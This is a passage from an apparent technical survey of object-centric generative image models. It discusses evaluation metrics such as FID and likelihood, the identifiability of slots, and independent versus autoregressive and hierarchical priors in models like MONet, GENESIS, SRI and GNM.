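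FID also doesn't detect copying, since a model that replays its training images scores very well. A common check is to show each sample beside its nearest training image. Theis and colleagues found that shifting photographs by two pixels was enough to change the nearest neighbour, so a model that stores slightly altered copies passes the check.

Structure accuracy (S-Acc) is the fraction of samples that obey a known rule. Jiang and Ahn sorted 250 generated images per model into successes and failures by hand, ignoring image quality unless a digit was unrecognisable. With 250 images, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03. The measure works only for data sets with an explicit rule, and it ignores variety, so a model that always drew the same valid scene would score 1.

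Jiang and Ahn's discriminator-steps test (D-Steps) trains a classifier to separate real from generated images and counts the training steps the classifier needs to reach 90% accuracy. More steps mean more realistic samples. The count depends on the classifier and its settings, so counts are comparable only within one experiment. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) points out that generated images often contain visual artefacts that make them too easy to tell from real ones.

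S-Acc and D-Steps can therefore rank models in opposite orders. Jiang and Ahn's Arrow Room data set shows four 3D objects, one of them an arrow that always points at the object with a unique shape. Only 3.6% of a plain VAE's samples followed the data set's rules, and the classifier needed 5,499 steps. For a variant of ConvDRAW, a VAE that builds an image over several drawing steps, 84.4% of samples followed the rules, but the classifier needed only 2,799 steps.

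### Likelihood and samples

Theis and colleagues use a simple construction to show how little the log-likelihood can depend on the samples. Let $p$ be a good density model and $q$ white noise. Build a new model that draws from $p$ 1% of the time and from $q$ the other 99%. For any image $x$,

$$\log\left[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\right] \ge \log p(x) - \log 100.$$

If a model's samples are replaced with noise 99% of the time, its log-likelihood falls by at most 4.61 nats per image. A 32 by 32 colour photograph has 3,072 values, so the loss is at most about 0.0015 nats per value. The log-likelihoods of different models on such images can differ by thousands of nats.

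The argument is weaker for small, simple images. On MNIST, a loss of 4.6 nats would be more than twice the gain from Bauer and Mnih's filter.

The construction is also an extreme case of the mismatch between prior and aggregate posterior. If we treat the choice between $p$ and $q$ as a binary latent, the good component has a prior probability of 0.01 but a posterior probability of almost 1 for practically every real image. The latent carries no information about which image it came from, so its whole KL of $\ln 100$ is mismatch. The mismatch in Hoffman and Johnson's largest VAE was about twice as large.

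Inference hardly suffers from the added noise. Suppose the task is to predict a label or some missing pixels from a given image $x$. The new model's prediction is a weighted average of the two components' predictions, and the good component's weight is

$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\ln p(x) - \ln q(x) - \ln 99\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. If the good component's log-density is higher by 1,000 nats, subtracting $\ln 99 = 4.6$ changes nothing and $\alpha$ is practically 1. Theis and colleagues conclude that good samples are generally unnecessary for good performance in applications such as classification and filling in missing pixels. For the same reason, good inference is poor evidence of good samples.

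A model with good samples and poor likelihood is just as easy to construct. One example stores its training photographs and returns a random one with imperceptible noise added. If the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and a new photograph differs from the nearest stored one by 20 levels at each of its 3,072 values, the model gives that photograph a log-likelihood of about −617,000 nats. Uniform noise over the 256 levels would give it about −17,000. However, a mixture that samples from this lookup table 99% of the time and from a good density model 1% of the time produces realistic images, and its log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats below the good model's.

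These constructions prove that likelihood and sample quality can diverge, but not that they usually do. Theis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which models with higher likelihoods also produced samples that fooled people more often. That experiment used small image patches, and all its models were trained to maximise likelihood. They suggest that the correlation may disappear for other training objectives. The correlation can also fail among models trained to maximise likelihood. On the digit scenes, ConvDRAW had a slightly better likelihood than Jiang and Ahn's model, but its samples broke the scenes' rules far more often.

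### Why density does not determine structure

A representation is disentangled if each of its entries responds to a single factor of variation, such as position or size. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the distribution of images alone does not determine which representation is disentangled.

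Suppose $z_1$ sets an object's horizontal position and $z_2$ its size, and both are independent standard Gaussians. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

Each new variable has variance 1, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second decoder could recover $z$ from $u$ and then apply the original decoder. The two models would have the same distribution of images, and therefore the same likelihood and FID. But in the second model, changing $u_1$ alone both moves and resizes the object.

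The theorem extends this to any prior that has a density and two or more independent entries. The proof passes each $z_i$ through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and then through the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, which makes it a standard Gaussian. It multiplies the result by an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries, such as $A = I - 2vv^\top$ for a suitable unit vector $v$, and then undoes the two earlier steps. The new latent has the same distribution as the old one, but each of its entries depends on every old entry. There are infinitely many such matrices.

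More data doesn't help, because any given image is equally likely under both models. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with supervised methods such as nearest-neighbour classification, which converge to the right answer with more data. Learning disentangled factors requires inductive biases, assumptions built into the model that match the data.

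An ordinary VAE already has one such bias. Its encoder usually treats the entries of $z$ as independent given the image, and rotating a Gaussian with unequal variances creates correlations that this encoder cannot represent. The ELBO can therefore favour one rotation over another, but the favoured rotation may not be the one a person would choose.

Locatello and colleagues tested how well such biases work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, combining six VAE-based methods with six regularisation strengths, 50 random seeds and seven data sets of small images, and scored them with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, and a model with a poor setting and a good seed often scored higher than one with a better setting and a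 bad seed.

They also looked for a way to pick the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the ELBO showed no consistent relationship with disentanglement. Settings that worked on one data set and measure matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 54.9% of the time on a different data set and measure. Models with higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably need fewer labelled examples for later tasks, though few of the models were well disentangled. All the models used ten latents and the same convolutional network, so the experiment doesn't cover models that divide a scene into objects.

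### Assumptions that identify objects

A latent is identifiable if every model that fits the data and satisfies the assumptions recovers the same latent, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. Object models usually represent a scene as a set of interchangeable vectors called slots, each describing one object. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* that slots are identifiable under two assumptions about the decoder.

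The decoder must be compositional, which means that each pixel depends on at most one slot. It must also be irreducible, which means that the parts of an object share information. Let $J_S$ be the matrix of derivatives of the pixels in a set $S$ with respect to the latents. Its rank counts how many independent latent directions affect those pixels. For any division of an object's pixels into two parts $S_1$ and $S_2$, irreducibility requires

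$$\operatorname{rank} J_{S_1\cup S_2} < \operatorname{rank} J_{S_1} + \operatorname{rank} J_{S_2}.$$

Suppose a scene contains a mug and another object, each described by a horizontal position, a vertical position and a colour, for six numbers in total. An incorrect model might put the left half of the mug in one slot and the right half in another. If each half depends on all three of the mug's numbers, the two slots need six numbers for the mug, and the other object's three bring the total to nine. A model with only six numbers cannot split the mug this way and still reconstruct the image. Spreading a half's information over several slots would make its pixels depend on more than one slot, which violates compositionality.

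Brady and colleagues make only one assumption about the latent distribution, that every combination of values is possible. Objects can otherwise depend on each other in any way, so the theorem holds for many distributions of scenes and gives no method for learning the right one. Exact rules violate the assumption. In MNIST-4, for example, the first digit's position determines the positions of the other three, so most combinations never occur.

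Brady and colleagues trained 180 models, with two, three or five slots, on synthetic data. They scored each model by how well its slots predicted their matching objects, minus how well each slot predicted the other object it captured best. Models with both low reconstruction error and nearly compositional decoders scored highest, as the theorem predicts.

The same general pattern appeared in three existing object models trained on images of simple shapes. These models had more latent dimensions than the scenes needed, which the theorem doesn't allow, and their slots contained information about other objects. The decoders presumably ignored this extra information, so the segmentations could still look correct. Translucent objects, reflections and the borders where one object hides another also break compositionality.

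In *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024) put the main assumption on the latents instead. Their method modifies slot attention, in which slots start from random values and repeatedly compete for the features of an image. In their version, each slot is a Gaussian with its own mean, variance and weight. At every step, the method computes the probability that each feature came from each Gaussian, then uses these probabilities to update the Gaussians. This is the usual way to fit a Gaussian mixture, applied separately to each image.

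The aggregate posterior over $M$ images with $K$ slots each is then a mixture of $MK$ Gaussians. The identifiability proof also requires a piecewise affine decoder (linear plus a shift on each piece), such as a network with leaky ReLU activations. If two such models produce the same images, their latents must be related by an affine map within a small enough region. Two finite Gaussian mixtures that agree on a small region agree everywhere, so this relationship extends to the whole space. The slots are therefore identifiable up to their order and an affine map.

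This result doesn't identify an object's separate attributes, because an affine map can still mix position and size within a slot. *LinSlot* (2026) divides each slot into blocks, one per attribute. It shows that the blocks are identifiable up to order and a shift if the slots are already fixed, the maps from blocks to slots are piecewise affine, and the number and size of the blocks meet certain conditions.

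### Whether sampling identified slots captures relations

The mixture in Kori and colleagues' method can also serve as a prior, so one can compose a new scene by drawing several slots from it and decoding them together. This gives the model identifiable structure and a density that is easy to sample, but the density covers only single slots. Their proof treats the slots as independent draws, and the covariance matrix of the combined vector is zero between different slots. The $K!$ components of the mixture over whole scenes differ only in the order of the same slots.

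In MNIST-4, ignoring the background, the mixture would contain 28 equally common kinds of slot, one for each combination of seven digit classes and four quadrants. Four independent draws would land in four different quadrants 9.4% of the time, and when they did, their classes would follow the rule one time in 343. About one sample in 3,700 would therefore meet both conditions, before checking the positions. Drawing all four slots from the Gaussians of a single training image would preserve the rule, but would produce a slight variation on that image.

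Kori and colleagues measured the FID of composed scenes on CLEVR, which shows simple solids scattered on a plain surface, and ObjectsRoom, which shows a few objects in a rendered room. These scenes have few relations between objects that a model could get wrong. The results also distinguish segmentation from sampling. One of the method's two variants uses separate projections for matching features to slots and for filling the slots.

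| Data set | Variant | Foreground ARI | FID of reconstructions | FID of composed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | With projections | 0.95 | 39.42 | 28.79 |
| CLEVR | Without | 0.85 | 52.70 | 28.50 |
| ObjectsRoom | With projections | 0.81 | 16.85 | 34.58 |
| ObjectsRoom | Without | 0.78 | 21.00 | 20.49 |

On CLEVR, the variant with projections segmented much better, but the two variants composed equally good scenes. On ObjectsRoom, they segmented about equally well, but the variant with projections composed clearly worse scenes. The CLEVR compositions also had better FIDs than the reconstructions, so FID here doesn't simply measure how well the prior matches the encoder's output.

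### Sample quality and usefulness

Engelcke and colleagues compared two VAEs with the same encoder and the same 64-dimensional latent. One had a spatial broadcast decoder, which copies the latent vector to every pixel position, appends the pixel's coordinates and applies convolutions. The other had a deconvolutional decoder, which enlarges a small feature map step by step into an image. They measured the FID of samples on GQN, a set of rendered rooms containing one to three objects, and on Multi-dSprites, which shows flat shapes on a plain background.

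The latents were tested by training small classifiers on 50,000 labelled images from ShapeStacks, a dataset of simulated towers of two to six blocks. The table also includes MONet, which splits a scene into parts but was not designed to generate scenes.

| Model | FID, GQN | FID, Multi-dSprites | Tower height | Tower stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, broadcast decoder | 145.5 | 89.8 | 78.6% | 60.1% |
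| VAE, deconvolutional decoder | 82.5 | 100.5 | 67.5% | 59.0% |
| MONet | 176.4 | 92.7 | 88.4% | 59.6% |

The deconvolutional VAE had a much better FID on GQN, but its latents were 11 points worse for predicting tower height. MONet had the worst GQN samples and the best latents for tower height. This is probably because walls, floor and sky fill most of a GQN image. The deconvolutional VAE drew fairly good backgrounds but blurry objects, and counting the blocks in a tower depends on the objects.

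The comparison is limited because the FIDs and the accuracies come from different data sets, and Engelcke and colleagues say only that GQN and ShapeStacks are somewhat similar. On Multi-dSprites the broadcast decoder had the better FID, so neither decoder is better at sampling in general. The three models' accuracies differed little on stability, which depends on exactly how the blocks rest on each other. Guessing would score 50% on that task. A similar question arises when researchers judge world models by video quality instead of by an agent's success at a task.

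## Models that find objects but cannot compose a scene

In Engelcke and colleagues' comparison, MONet had the best latents for predicting a tower's height and the worst samples of GQN rooms. Models that learn to separate objects without labels often have this combination of useful latents and poor samples. *QASA* (2026) sorts the early ones into those that put a bounding box around each object and those that build the image from full-sized layers, each with a mask that determines which pixels it supplies. Most models in both families assume that a scene's objects are independent of each other, which makes objects easier to find but new scenes harder to generate.

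### Bounding boxes

*Attend, Infer, Repeat* (Eslami, Heess and colleagues, 2016) introduced AIR, an early bounding-box model. To generate an image, AIR draws the number of objects, then an appearance vector, a position and a scale for each one. A decoder turns each appearance vector into a small patch, which the model resizes, moves into place and adds to the canvas.

The encoder describes one object per step. It first outputs a presence variable, where 1 means there is another object to describe and 0 ends the process. It then infers the object's position and scale, crops that region of the image and infers the object's appearance from the crop. Each step also depends on the results of earlier steps, so that the encoder doesn't describe the same object twice.

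Eslami and colleagues trained AIR on 60,000 images, each containing zero, one or two MNIST digits, and allowed the encoder up to three steps. Without any labels, it learned to count and locate the digits and never to use the third step. They attribute this to two opposing pressures in the ELBO. Leaving out a digit makes the reconstruction worse, but describing an extra object increases the KL term, so a box over a blank region would increase the KL without improving the reconstruction.

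AIR's prior fits these images poorly. It draws the number of digits from a geometric distribution, in which the probability changes by the same factor from each count to the next, so it cannot give zero, one and two digits equal probability and three digits none. It also places each digit independently, so some digits will overlap in samples, though none did in training. Eslami and colleagues note that a prior with dependencies between objects would fit into the same framework, but their main aim was to understand scenes.

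Processing objects one at a time is slow when there are many. *SPACE* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2020) instead divides the image into a grid of cells, each describing at most one nearby object. Each cell has latents for presence, position, size, depth (which determines which object hides which) and appearance. A separate module models the background.

An earlier grid model processed its cells in sequence so that each could take its neighbours into account. Lin and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary because each cell's input already includes the surrounding area. They add that two physical objects cannot occupy the same place, so the cells should interfere with each other very little. In their experiments, a model that processed all the cells in parallel detected objects about as well and trained much faster.

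SPACE's encoder can treat the grid cells as independent because it receives the image, but its prior also treats them as independent and has no image to determine how many objects there are. Suppose every scene in a data set contains four objects, and each cell of a 4 by 4 grid is occupied in a quarter of the scenes. The best independent prior switches on each cell with probability 0.25, and only 22.5% of its samples contain four objects. Even in those samples, the objects' positions, shapes and colours would fit together only by chance.

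### Masks that sum to one

Bounding boxes suit compact objects but not walls, floors or irregular shapes. *MONet* (Burgess, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) uses masks instead. An attention network builds the masks in steps, tracking how much of each pixel remains unexplained and assigning a fraction of that remainder to each new mask. If the fractions at some pixel are 0.9 and then 0.5, the first mask gets 0.9 of the pixel and the second gets half of the remaining 0.1. The final mask takes whatever is left, here 0.05, so the masks always sum to one. A single VAE then runs once per mask, encoding the masked region into a slot and decoding the slot into an appearance and a mask.

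No term in MONet's loss refers to objects. To see why MONet might still learn to separate them, Burgess and colleagues supplied its VAE with masks for the rendered rooms of Objects Room. With the true masks for the floor, walls, sky and objects, the VAE reconstructed the rooms much better than when it encoded the whole image in one pass, at nearly the same KL. With masks from a different image, it did worse than in either case. A network of limited size does better when it can process similar parts one at a time, so training can lower the loss by moving the masks towards such parts.

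*Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference* (Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues, 2019) introduces IODINE, which infers all the slots together. A shared decoder gives each slot an appearance and a score at every pixel, and a softmax across slots turns the scores into masks that sum to one at each pixel. Inference is difficult because any slot could explain any pixel, and once one slot does, the others no longer need to. IODINE therefore starts from a guess, decodes it, and uses the remaining errors and the gradient of the ELBO to revise every slot, repeating this several times. This works, but it takes a lot of computation because each revision has to decode the image and compute a gradient.

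### How slots compete

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, took the decoder out of the loop. A convolutional network turns the image into $N$ feature vectors, one for each location. The $K$ slots start as random draws from a single Gaussian whose mean and variance training adjusts. The method then scores how well each feature $i$ matches each slot $j$. This score $M_{ij}$ is a scaled dot product of learned projections of the two vectors. A softmax over the slots converts the scores to attention weights:

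$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}$$

The slots compete for features because the sum in the denominator runs over slots. Each feature's attention weights add up to one across the slots, so if one slot's weight on a feature rises, the total weight of the others must fall. Ordinary attention normalises over the features instead, which would allow two slots to concentrate on the same object.

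Each slot then averages the features, weighted by its attention, and a small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's previous value. If a feature scores 1 with slot A and 0 with slot B, A gets 73% of it and B gets 27%. The update moves A towards similar features. If the scores in the next round are 4 and 0, A gets 98%. Over repeated rounds, small random differences between the slots grow into a division of the image. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds.

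All slots start from the same distribution and share weights, so any slot can take any object, and the objects come out in random order. For comparison, Locatello and colleagues trained a network that maps the features directly to slots in a fixed order. The table shows the foreground ARI (×100) on CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, Multi-dSprites, and Tetrominoes, a dataset of Tetris-like pieces.

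| Model | CLEVR | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | not reported |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| Slot attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| Fixed-order network | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

*QASA* describes slot attention as a mainstream approach of recent years. The original version of slot attention cannot generate scenes, because Locatello and colleagues trained it only to reconstruct images, with no KL term and no prior over slots. The slots' starting values are drawn from a Gaussian, but this is not a prior over slots, because the decoder only receives slots after three rounds of attention have fitted them to an image.

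Attaching an ordinary VAE to slot attention would give a distribution to sample from, but Wang, Liu and Dauwels (2023) point out in *Slot-VAE* that the sampled images would still make no sense because the slots would be completely independent of one another. Kori and colleagues' version of slot attention, which has a distribution over slots, has the same limitation.

### What independence costs

An independent prior helps a model find objects because the KL term is larger when two slots encode the same information. Suppose a digit belongs to one of seven equally common classes. If one slot holds the whole digit, encoding the class adds $\ln 7 = 1.95$ nats to the KL term. If two slots each hold half of the digit, both halves reveal the class, and under an independent prior the two slots together add 3.89 nats. Wang and colleagues add an extra penalty towards an independent prior to encourage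 each slot to capture a single object.

The same charge applies to whole objects that depend on each other. The mismatch between the aggregate posterior $q(z)$ and any prior that treats the slots as independent splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_k p_k(z_k)\Big) = \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_k q(z_k)\Big) + \sum_k \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_k)\,\|\,p_k(z_k)\big)$$

Here $q(z_k)$ is the marginal of the aggregate posterior for slot $k$. Setting every $p_k$ equal to $q(z_k)$ makes the sum on the right zero, so the best independent prior is the product of the marginals. The remaining term is the total correlation, the sum of the slots' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, which no independent prior can reduce.

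In MNIST-4, each quadrant shows seven classes equally often, so with one slot per quadrant the separate entropies add up to $4\ln 7$. The class of one digit determines the other three, so the joint entropy is $\ln 7$. The total correlation is the difference, $3\ln 7$, or about 5.84 nats. The best independent prior, described earlier, produces a valid combination of classes only 0.29% of the time (7 of $7^4 = 2{,}401$ combinations).

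The positions make this much worse. If the encoder distinguishes ten positions along each axis, each digit has 100 possible places and the first digit's place determines the rest. This adds $3\ln 100$, or 13.8 nats, to the total correlation, and only one independent draw in a million has all four positions right. If the slots are interchangeable and come out in random order, the total correlation for classes and quadrants also rises, from 5.84 to 8.2 nats, which corresponds to the one valid sample in 3,700 for Kori and colleagues' mixture.

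The encoder could also reduce the total correlation by dropping information about the digits' classes, but that would spoil the reconstructions. It could instead put all four digits in one slot, since the prior doesn't assume independence within a slot, but then the model would no longer separate the objects.

The 5.84 nats are also small compared with other differences between models. The models that Jiang and Ahn compared on MNIST-4 had log-likelihoods ranging from 10,496 to 11,036 nats, a spread of 540. A model can gain far more likelihood by drawing strokes accurately than by learning which digits go together.

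Standard benchmarks rarely expose this problem. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, trained 250 models on five popular data sets, using MONet, GENESIS, slot attention, SPACE and ordinary VAEs. They note that the objects' properties are independent of each other in all five. Positions in ShapeStacks are presumably an exception, since blocks have to rest on each other. Objects' properties were easier to predict from the latents of models with better ARI scores, and ARI also tended to be higher when reconstruction error was lower. These results are good evidence that the models find objects, but none of these measurements uses the prior.

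### GENESIS

One way to keep separate slots and still model their relations is to generate them in sequence. For any joint distribution, one can write

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_K) = p(z_1)\,p(z_2|z_1)\cdots p(z_K|z_1,\dots,z_{K-1}),$$

so a prior of this form, called autoregressive, could in principle remove the total correlation entirely. In MNIST-4, if the first slot holds a 3 at the top left, the distribution for the second could put all its probability on a 4 at the top right.

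GENESIS gives each component of a scene two latents, $z^m_k$ for its mask and $z^c_k$ for its appearance. Its prior is

$$p(z^m, z^c) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(z^m_k\,|\,z^m_1,\dots,z^m_{k-1})\;p(z^c_k\,|\,z^m_k).$$

A recurrent network carries information from one mask latent to the next, and every factor is Gaussian. A decoder turns each mask latent into a fraction $f_k$ for every pixel. The masks $\pi_k$ then follow the same stick-breaking rule as in MONet:

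$$\pi_k = f_k\Big(1 - \sum_{j<k}\pi_j\Big), \qquad \pi_K = 1 - \sum_{j<K}\pi_j$$

A second decoder turns each appearance latent into an image-sized layer, and the masks blend the layers. The encoder also infers the latents in sequence, conditioning each one on the image and the earlier mask latents. Engelcke and colleagues trained GENESIS with GECO and chose a loose reconstruction target to favour sample quality over sharp reconstructions.

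MONet uses the same arithmetic for its masks, but its attention network needs an image as input. Without one, the masks must come from the VAE, which decodes each slot separately. But training combines the slots using the attention network's masks, so the VAE's masks never had to fit together into a complete scene. In GENESIS, the masks come from latents that can be sampled from the prior.

After training on GQN rooms, GENESIS generated scenes in a consistent order. The first component was the floor and sky, the next three were objects (some left empty when the room had fewer than three), and the last three were the walls. In MONet's samples, the components didn't fit together. Engelcke and colleagues measured FID, where lower is better, on 10,000 samples per model. GENESIS scored 24.9 on Multi-dSprites and 80.5 on GQN, while MONet scored 92.7 and 176.4.

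GENESIS may not have achieved this by learning how objects relate. Multi-dSprites scenes contain one to four randomly chosen shapes on a randomly coloured background, so there is little to learn about which shapes go together. But the components still depend on each other, because the masks have to fill the image with exactly one background. The prior may have improved the FID mostly by learning this. On GQN, the deconvolutional VAE, which doesn't separate objects, had an FID of 82.5, almost the same as GENESIS.

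GENESIS kept the benefits of representing objects separately. On ShapeStacks, its foreground ARI was 0.73, against MONet's 0.63, and its latents gave the best predictions of whether a tower was stable, at 64.0%. Its height predictions, at 80.3%, were less accurate than MONet's. GENESIS-S, a simplified variant with a single latent per component, had a better FID on GQN (70.2) than the full model but drew all the foreground objects in one step.

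The full model is also limited because each appearance depends only on its own mask latent. In Jiang and Ahn's Arrow Room, all the objects in an image are made of the same material. GENESIS can match the materials only if the mask latents also encode the material. Neither GENESIS-S nor the next version of the model has this restriction.

### The order of objects

GENESIS's encoder must learn an order for processing a scene, although objects have no natural order. Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner (2021), in *GENESIS-V2*, argue that this can harm object learning because slots at different places in the sequence receive training signals of different strength. They suggest that this may explain why some models put everything into one slot.

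GENESIS-V2 instead finds objects by clustering pixels. A network gives every pixel an embedding, a vector that includes the pixel's coordinates so that two identical objects in different places get different embeddings. The algorithm picks a random pixel that doesn't yet belong to a cluster and compares its embedding with all the others. The similarities, from 1 for identical embeddings down towards 0, form a mask over the part of the image still unexplained. The algorithm repeats this until little is left, which it assigns to a final mask. The encoder then computes one latent per mask, covering both shape and appearance, and treats the latents as independent given the image.

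This removes the need for a fixed number of slots and a recurrent encoder, but it makes the prior's task harder because the prior is still autoregressive and the slots now reach it in random order. If the first slot in the MNIST-4 example holds the 3 at the top left, a fixed order always puts the 4 at the top right in the second slot. With a random order, the second slot is equally likely to hold the 4, the 5 at the bottom right or the 6 at the bottom left. A single Gaussian has to cover these three separate clusters, so much of its probability falls between them, as in the earlier example with two clusters.

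Emami, He and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Improving the Generation Quality of Autoregressive Slot VAEs*, identify the missing order as a likely reason why such models sample poorly. They compare slots with pixels, which models can always generate from the top left. Outdoor photographs often have blue sky in that corner, so the first step of a pixel model is easier to learn. Their own model, SRI, learns an order for objects and adds a global latent $s$, a vector that describes the whole scene:

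$$p(x,z,s) = p(s)\,p(z_1|s)\prod_{k=2}^{K} p(z_k|z_1,\dots,z_{k-1},s)\;p(x|z)$$

SRI, short for "segregate, relate, imagine", infers the latents in three stages. It first extracts slots in random order with an existing method such as GENESIS-V2. A network that ignores their order then summarises the slots and their relations in $s$. Finally, SRI uses its prior to generate an ordered set of slots from $s$, matches each to the most similar slot from the image, and rearranges the image's slots into the prior's order.

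The matching makes sense only if the generated scene resembles the input. Emami and colleagues therefore add a loss term that rewards the prior for producing good images when it starts from the $s$ of a real scene. They considered having the encoder assign objects to slots in a fixed order from the start, such as always putting the lowest block of a tower in slot 1, but found this surprisingly difficult.

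### Strict rules

Wang and colleagues compiled scores for the three sequential models. They took the Objects Room and ShapeStacks scores from earlier papers and measured the Arrow Room scores themselves.

| Model | ARI, Objects Room | ARI, ShapeStacks | FID, Objects Room | FID, ShapeStacks | FID, Arrow Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENESIS | 0.63 | 0.70 | 62.8 | 186.8 | 173.8 |
| GENESIS-V2 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 52.6 | 112.7 | 111.8 |
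| SRI | 0.83 | 0.78 | 48.4 | 70.4 | 123.3 |

SRI segments about as well as GENESIS-V2, so a better FID probably reflects better generation. On Objects Room, the gain is within the variation between training runs. On ShapeStacks, where a tower makes sense only if its blocks rest on each other, the FID fell by 42 points. But on Arrow Room, SRI did worse than GENESIS-V2, and no sequential model followed the scene's rules in more than a fifth of its samples.

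Jiang and Ahn had already tested GENESIS on scenes with exact rules. On MNIST-4, 29.6% of its samples were valid, about a hundred times the rate for the best independent prior. They also found that GENESIS failed to separate objects of the same colour. All the digits are white, so some of the matching digits may have come from a single slot, in which case the sequential prior would explain less of the result. Many of the digits were also too blurry to recognise, which lowered the score.

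On MNIST-10, which has ten digits and more complicated rules, none of GENESIS's 250 samples was valid. The plain VAE and the standard ConvDRAW also produced no valid samples, so this failure is not limited to sequential object models.

Errors also accumulate when the prior samples objects in sequence. If each new object fits the previous ones 90% of the time, a scene of four objects is valid 73% of the time and a scene of ten only 39%. After a mistake, the prior must continue from a partial scene unlike any in training.

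Some rules are also hard to follow when objects are generated one at a time, such as the rule for the arrow in Arrow Room. If the model draws the arrow first, it has to choose a direction before placing any target, then put the right object along that line. If it draws the arrow last, the direction depends on the shapes and positions of all three other objects. Either order could work with exact conditional distributions, but these models use a single Gaussian from a small recurrent network for each factor. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a prior isn't strong enough for the structure of Arrow Room.

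The rules also affected how the models divided the image. On Arrow Room, the object slots of GENESIS-V2 and SRI contained large parts of the background, although both models had separated objects well on the other data sets. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the positions of the objects depend on each other too strongly for these models, which learn a simpler way of splitting the scene instead. The mixed slots reconstructed the images successfully but contributed to very blurry samples.

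## Two-layer latents: a global vector that generates the objects

GENESIS, GENESIS-V2 and SRI generate objects one after another, and on Arrow Room at most a fifth of each model's samples followed the rules. Another approach is to draw one vector for the whole scene and then generate all the objects from it in parallel. Jiang and Ahn's Generative Neurosymbolic Machines (GNM) does this with a grid of bounding boxes in the lower layer. Slot-VAE, by Wang and colleagues, uses slots instead.

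### How one vector makes objects depend on each other

GNM's generative model has two layers of latents:

$$p(x) = \iint p(x|z^s)\,p(z^s|z^g)\,p(z^g)\,dz^s\,dz^g$$

The global latent $z^g$ is a distributed vector, and the structured latent $z^s$ holds the presence, position, depth and appearance of each object. The decoder receives only $z^s$, so $z^g$ can affect the image only by changing the objects. In an ordinary VAE, the decoder would turn $z^g$ directly into pixels.

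Once $z^g$ is known, the objects are independent of each other. Averaged over all values of $z^g$, their distribution is

$$p(z^s) = \int p(z^g)\prod_k p(z^s_k|z^g)\,dz^g,$$

which is a mixture of independent distributions, and such a mixture is usually not independent. Suppose that in MNIST-4 the global latent determines the class $c$ of the top-left digit. The top-left object then comes out as a $c$, the top-right one as a $c+1$, and so on, although the model draws each of them separately. Every combination of classes is then valid.

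The total correlation of the objects has a simple form in this model:

$$\mathrm{TC}(z^s) = \sum_k I(z^s_k; z^g) - I(z^s; z^g)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information. In MNIST-4, each digit's class shares $\ln 7$ nats with the global latent, and the four classes together share the same amount. A global latent that carries 1.95 nats can therefore account for all 5.84 nats of total correlation. If each digit also has 100 possible places, the global latent must carry $\ln 700 = 6.55$ nats and accounts for 19.7 nats of total correlation.

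This works only if the global latent determines everything the objects have in common. Suppose it leaves $c$ undetermined, with 3 and 4 equally likely. The model then samples $c$ separately for each of the four objects, and all four get the same value only one time in eight.

### GNM's objects and encoder

GNM divides each 128 by 128 pixel image into a 4 by 4 grid. From $z^g$ it builds a feature map $f$ with one vector per cell, and a small network turns each vector into distributions for one object's latents, so a scene can contain at most 16 objects. The object latents are Gaussian, except for presence. The background has its own latent, $z^b$, which describes only appearance.

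GNM's renderer resembles the one in SPACE, the earlier grid model. The two models differ mainly in their priors, since GNM generates all the cells from $z^g$.

The encoder treats the parts as independent given the image:

$$q(z^g, z^s, z^b|x) = q(z^g|x)\,q(z^b|x)\prod_{h,w} q(z^s_{hw}|x)$$

A convolutional network reduces the image to a 4 by 4 feature map $f^x$, from which the encoder computes all the latents. The same network turns $f^x$ into object latents during inference and the generated feature map $f$ into object latents during generation. Jiang and Ahn share it to keep the generated feature maps consistent with those from real images. The upper layer therefore has to produce feature maps that resemble the encoder's, but doesn't have to learn what a digit looks like.

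Adding the upper layer did not make GNM worse at finding objects. On MNIST-10, GNM and SPACE both had an average precision of 0.905 for bounding boxes, where a box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. A small classifier correctly identified 98.4% of the digits from GNM's appearance vectors and 98.0% from SPACE's.

### StructDRAW

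The simplest prior for $z^g$ is a standard Gaussian. Jiang and Ahn expected it to be too rigid for scenes with complicated layouts, so they replaced it with StructDRAW, which builds the feature map over $L$ steps. At each step $\ell$:

1. A network computes the mean and variance of a vector $z_\ell$ from the recurrent state left by the previous step.
2. The model draws $z_\ell$ from that Gaussian.
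3. Another network turns $z_\ell$ into a feature map and updates the recurrent state.
4. A convolutional layer converts the state into a contribution, which the model adds to $f$.

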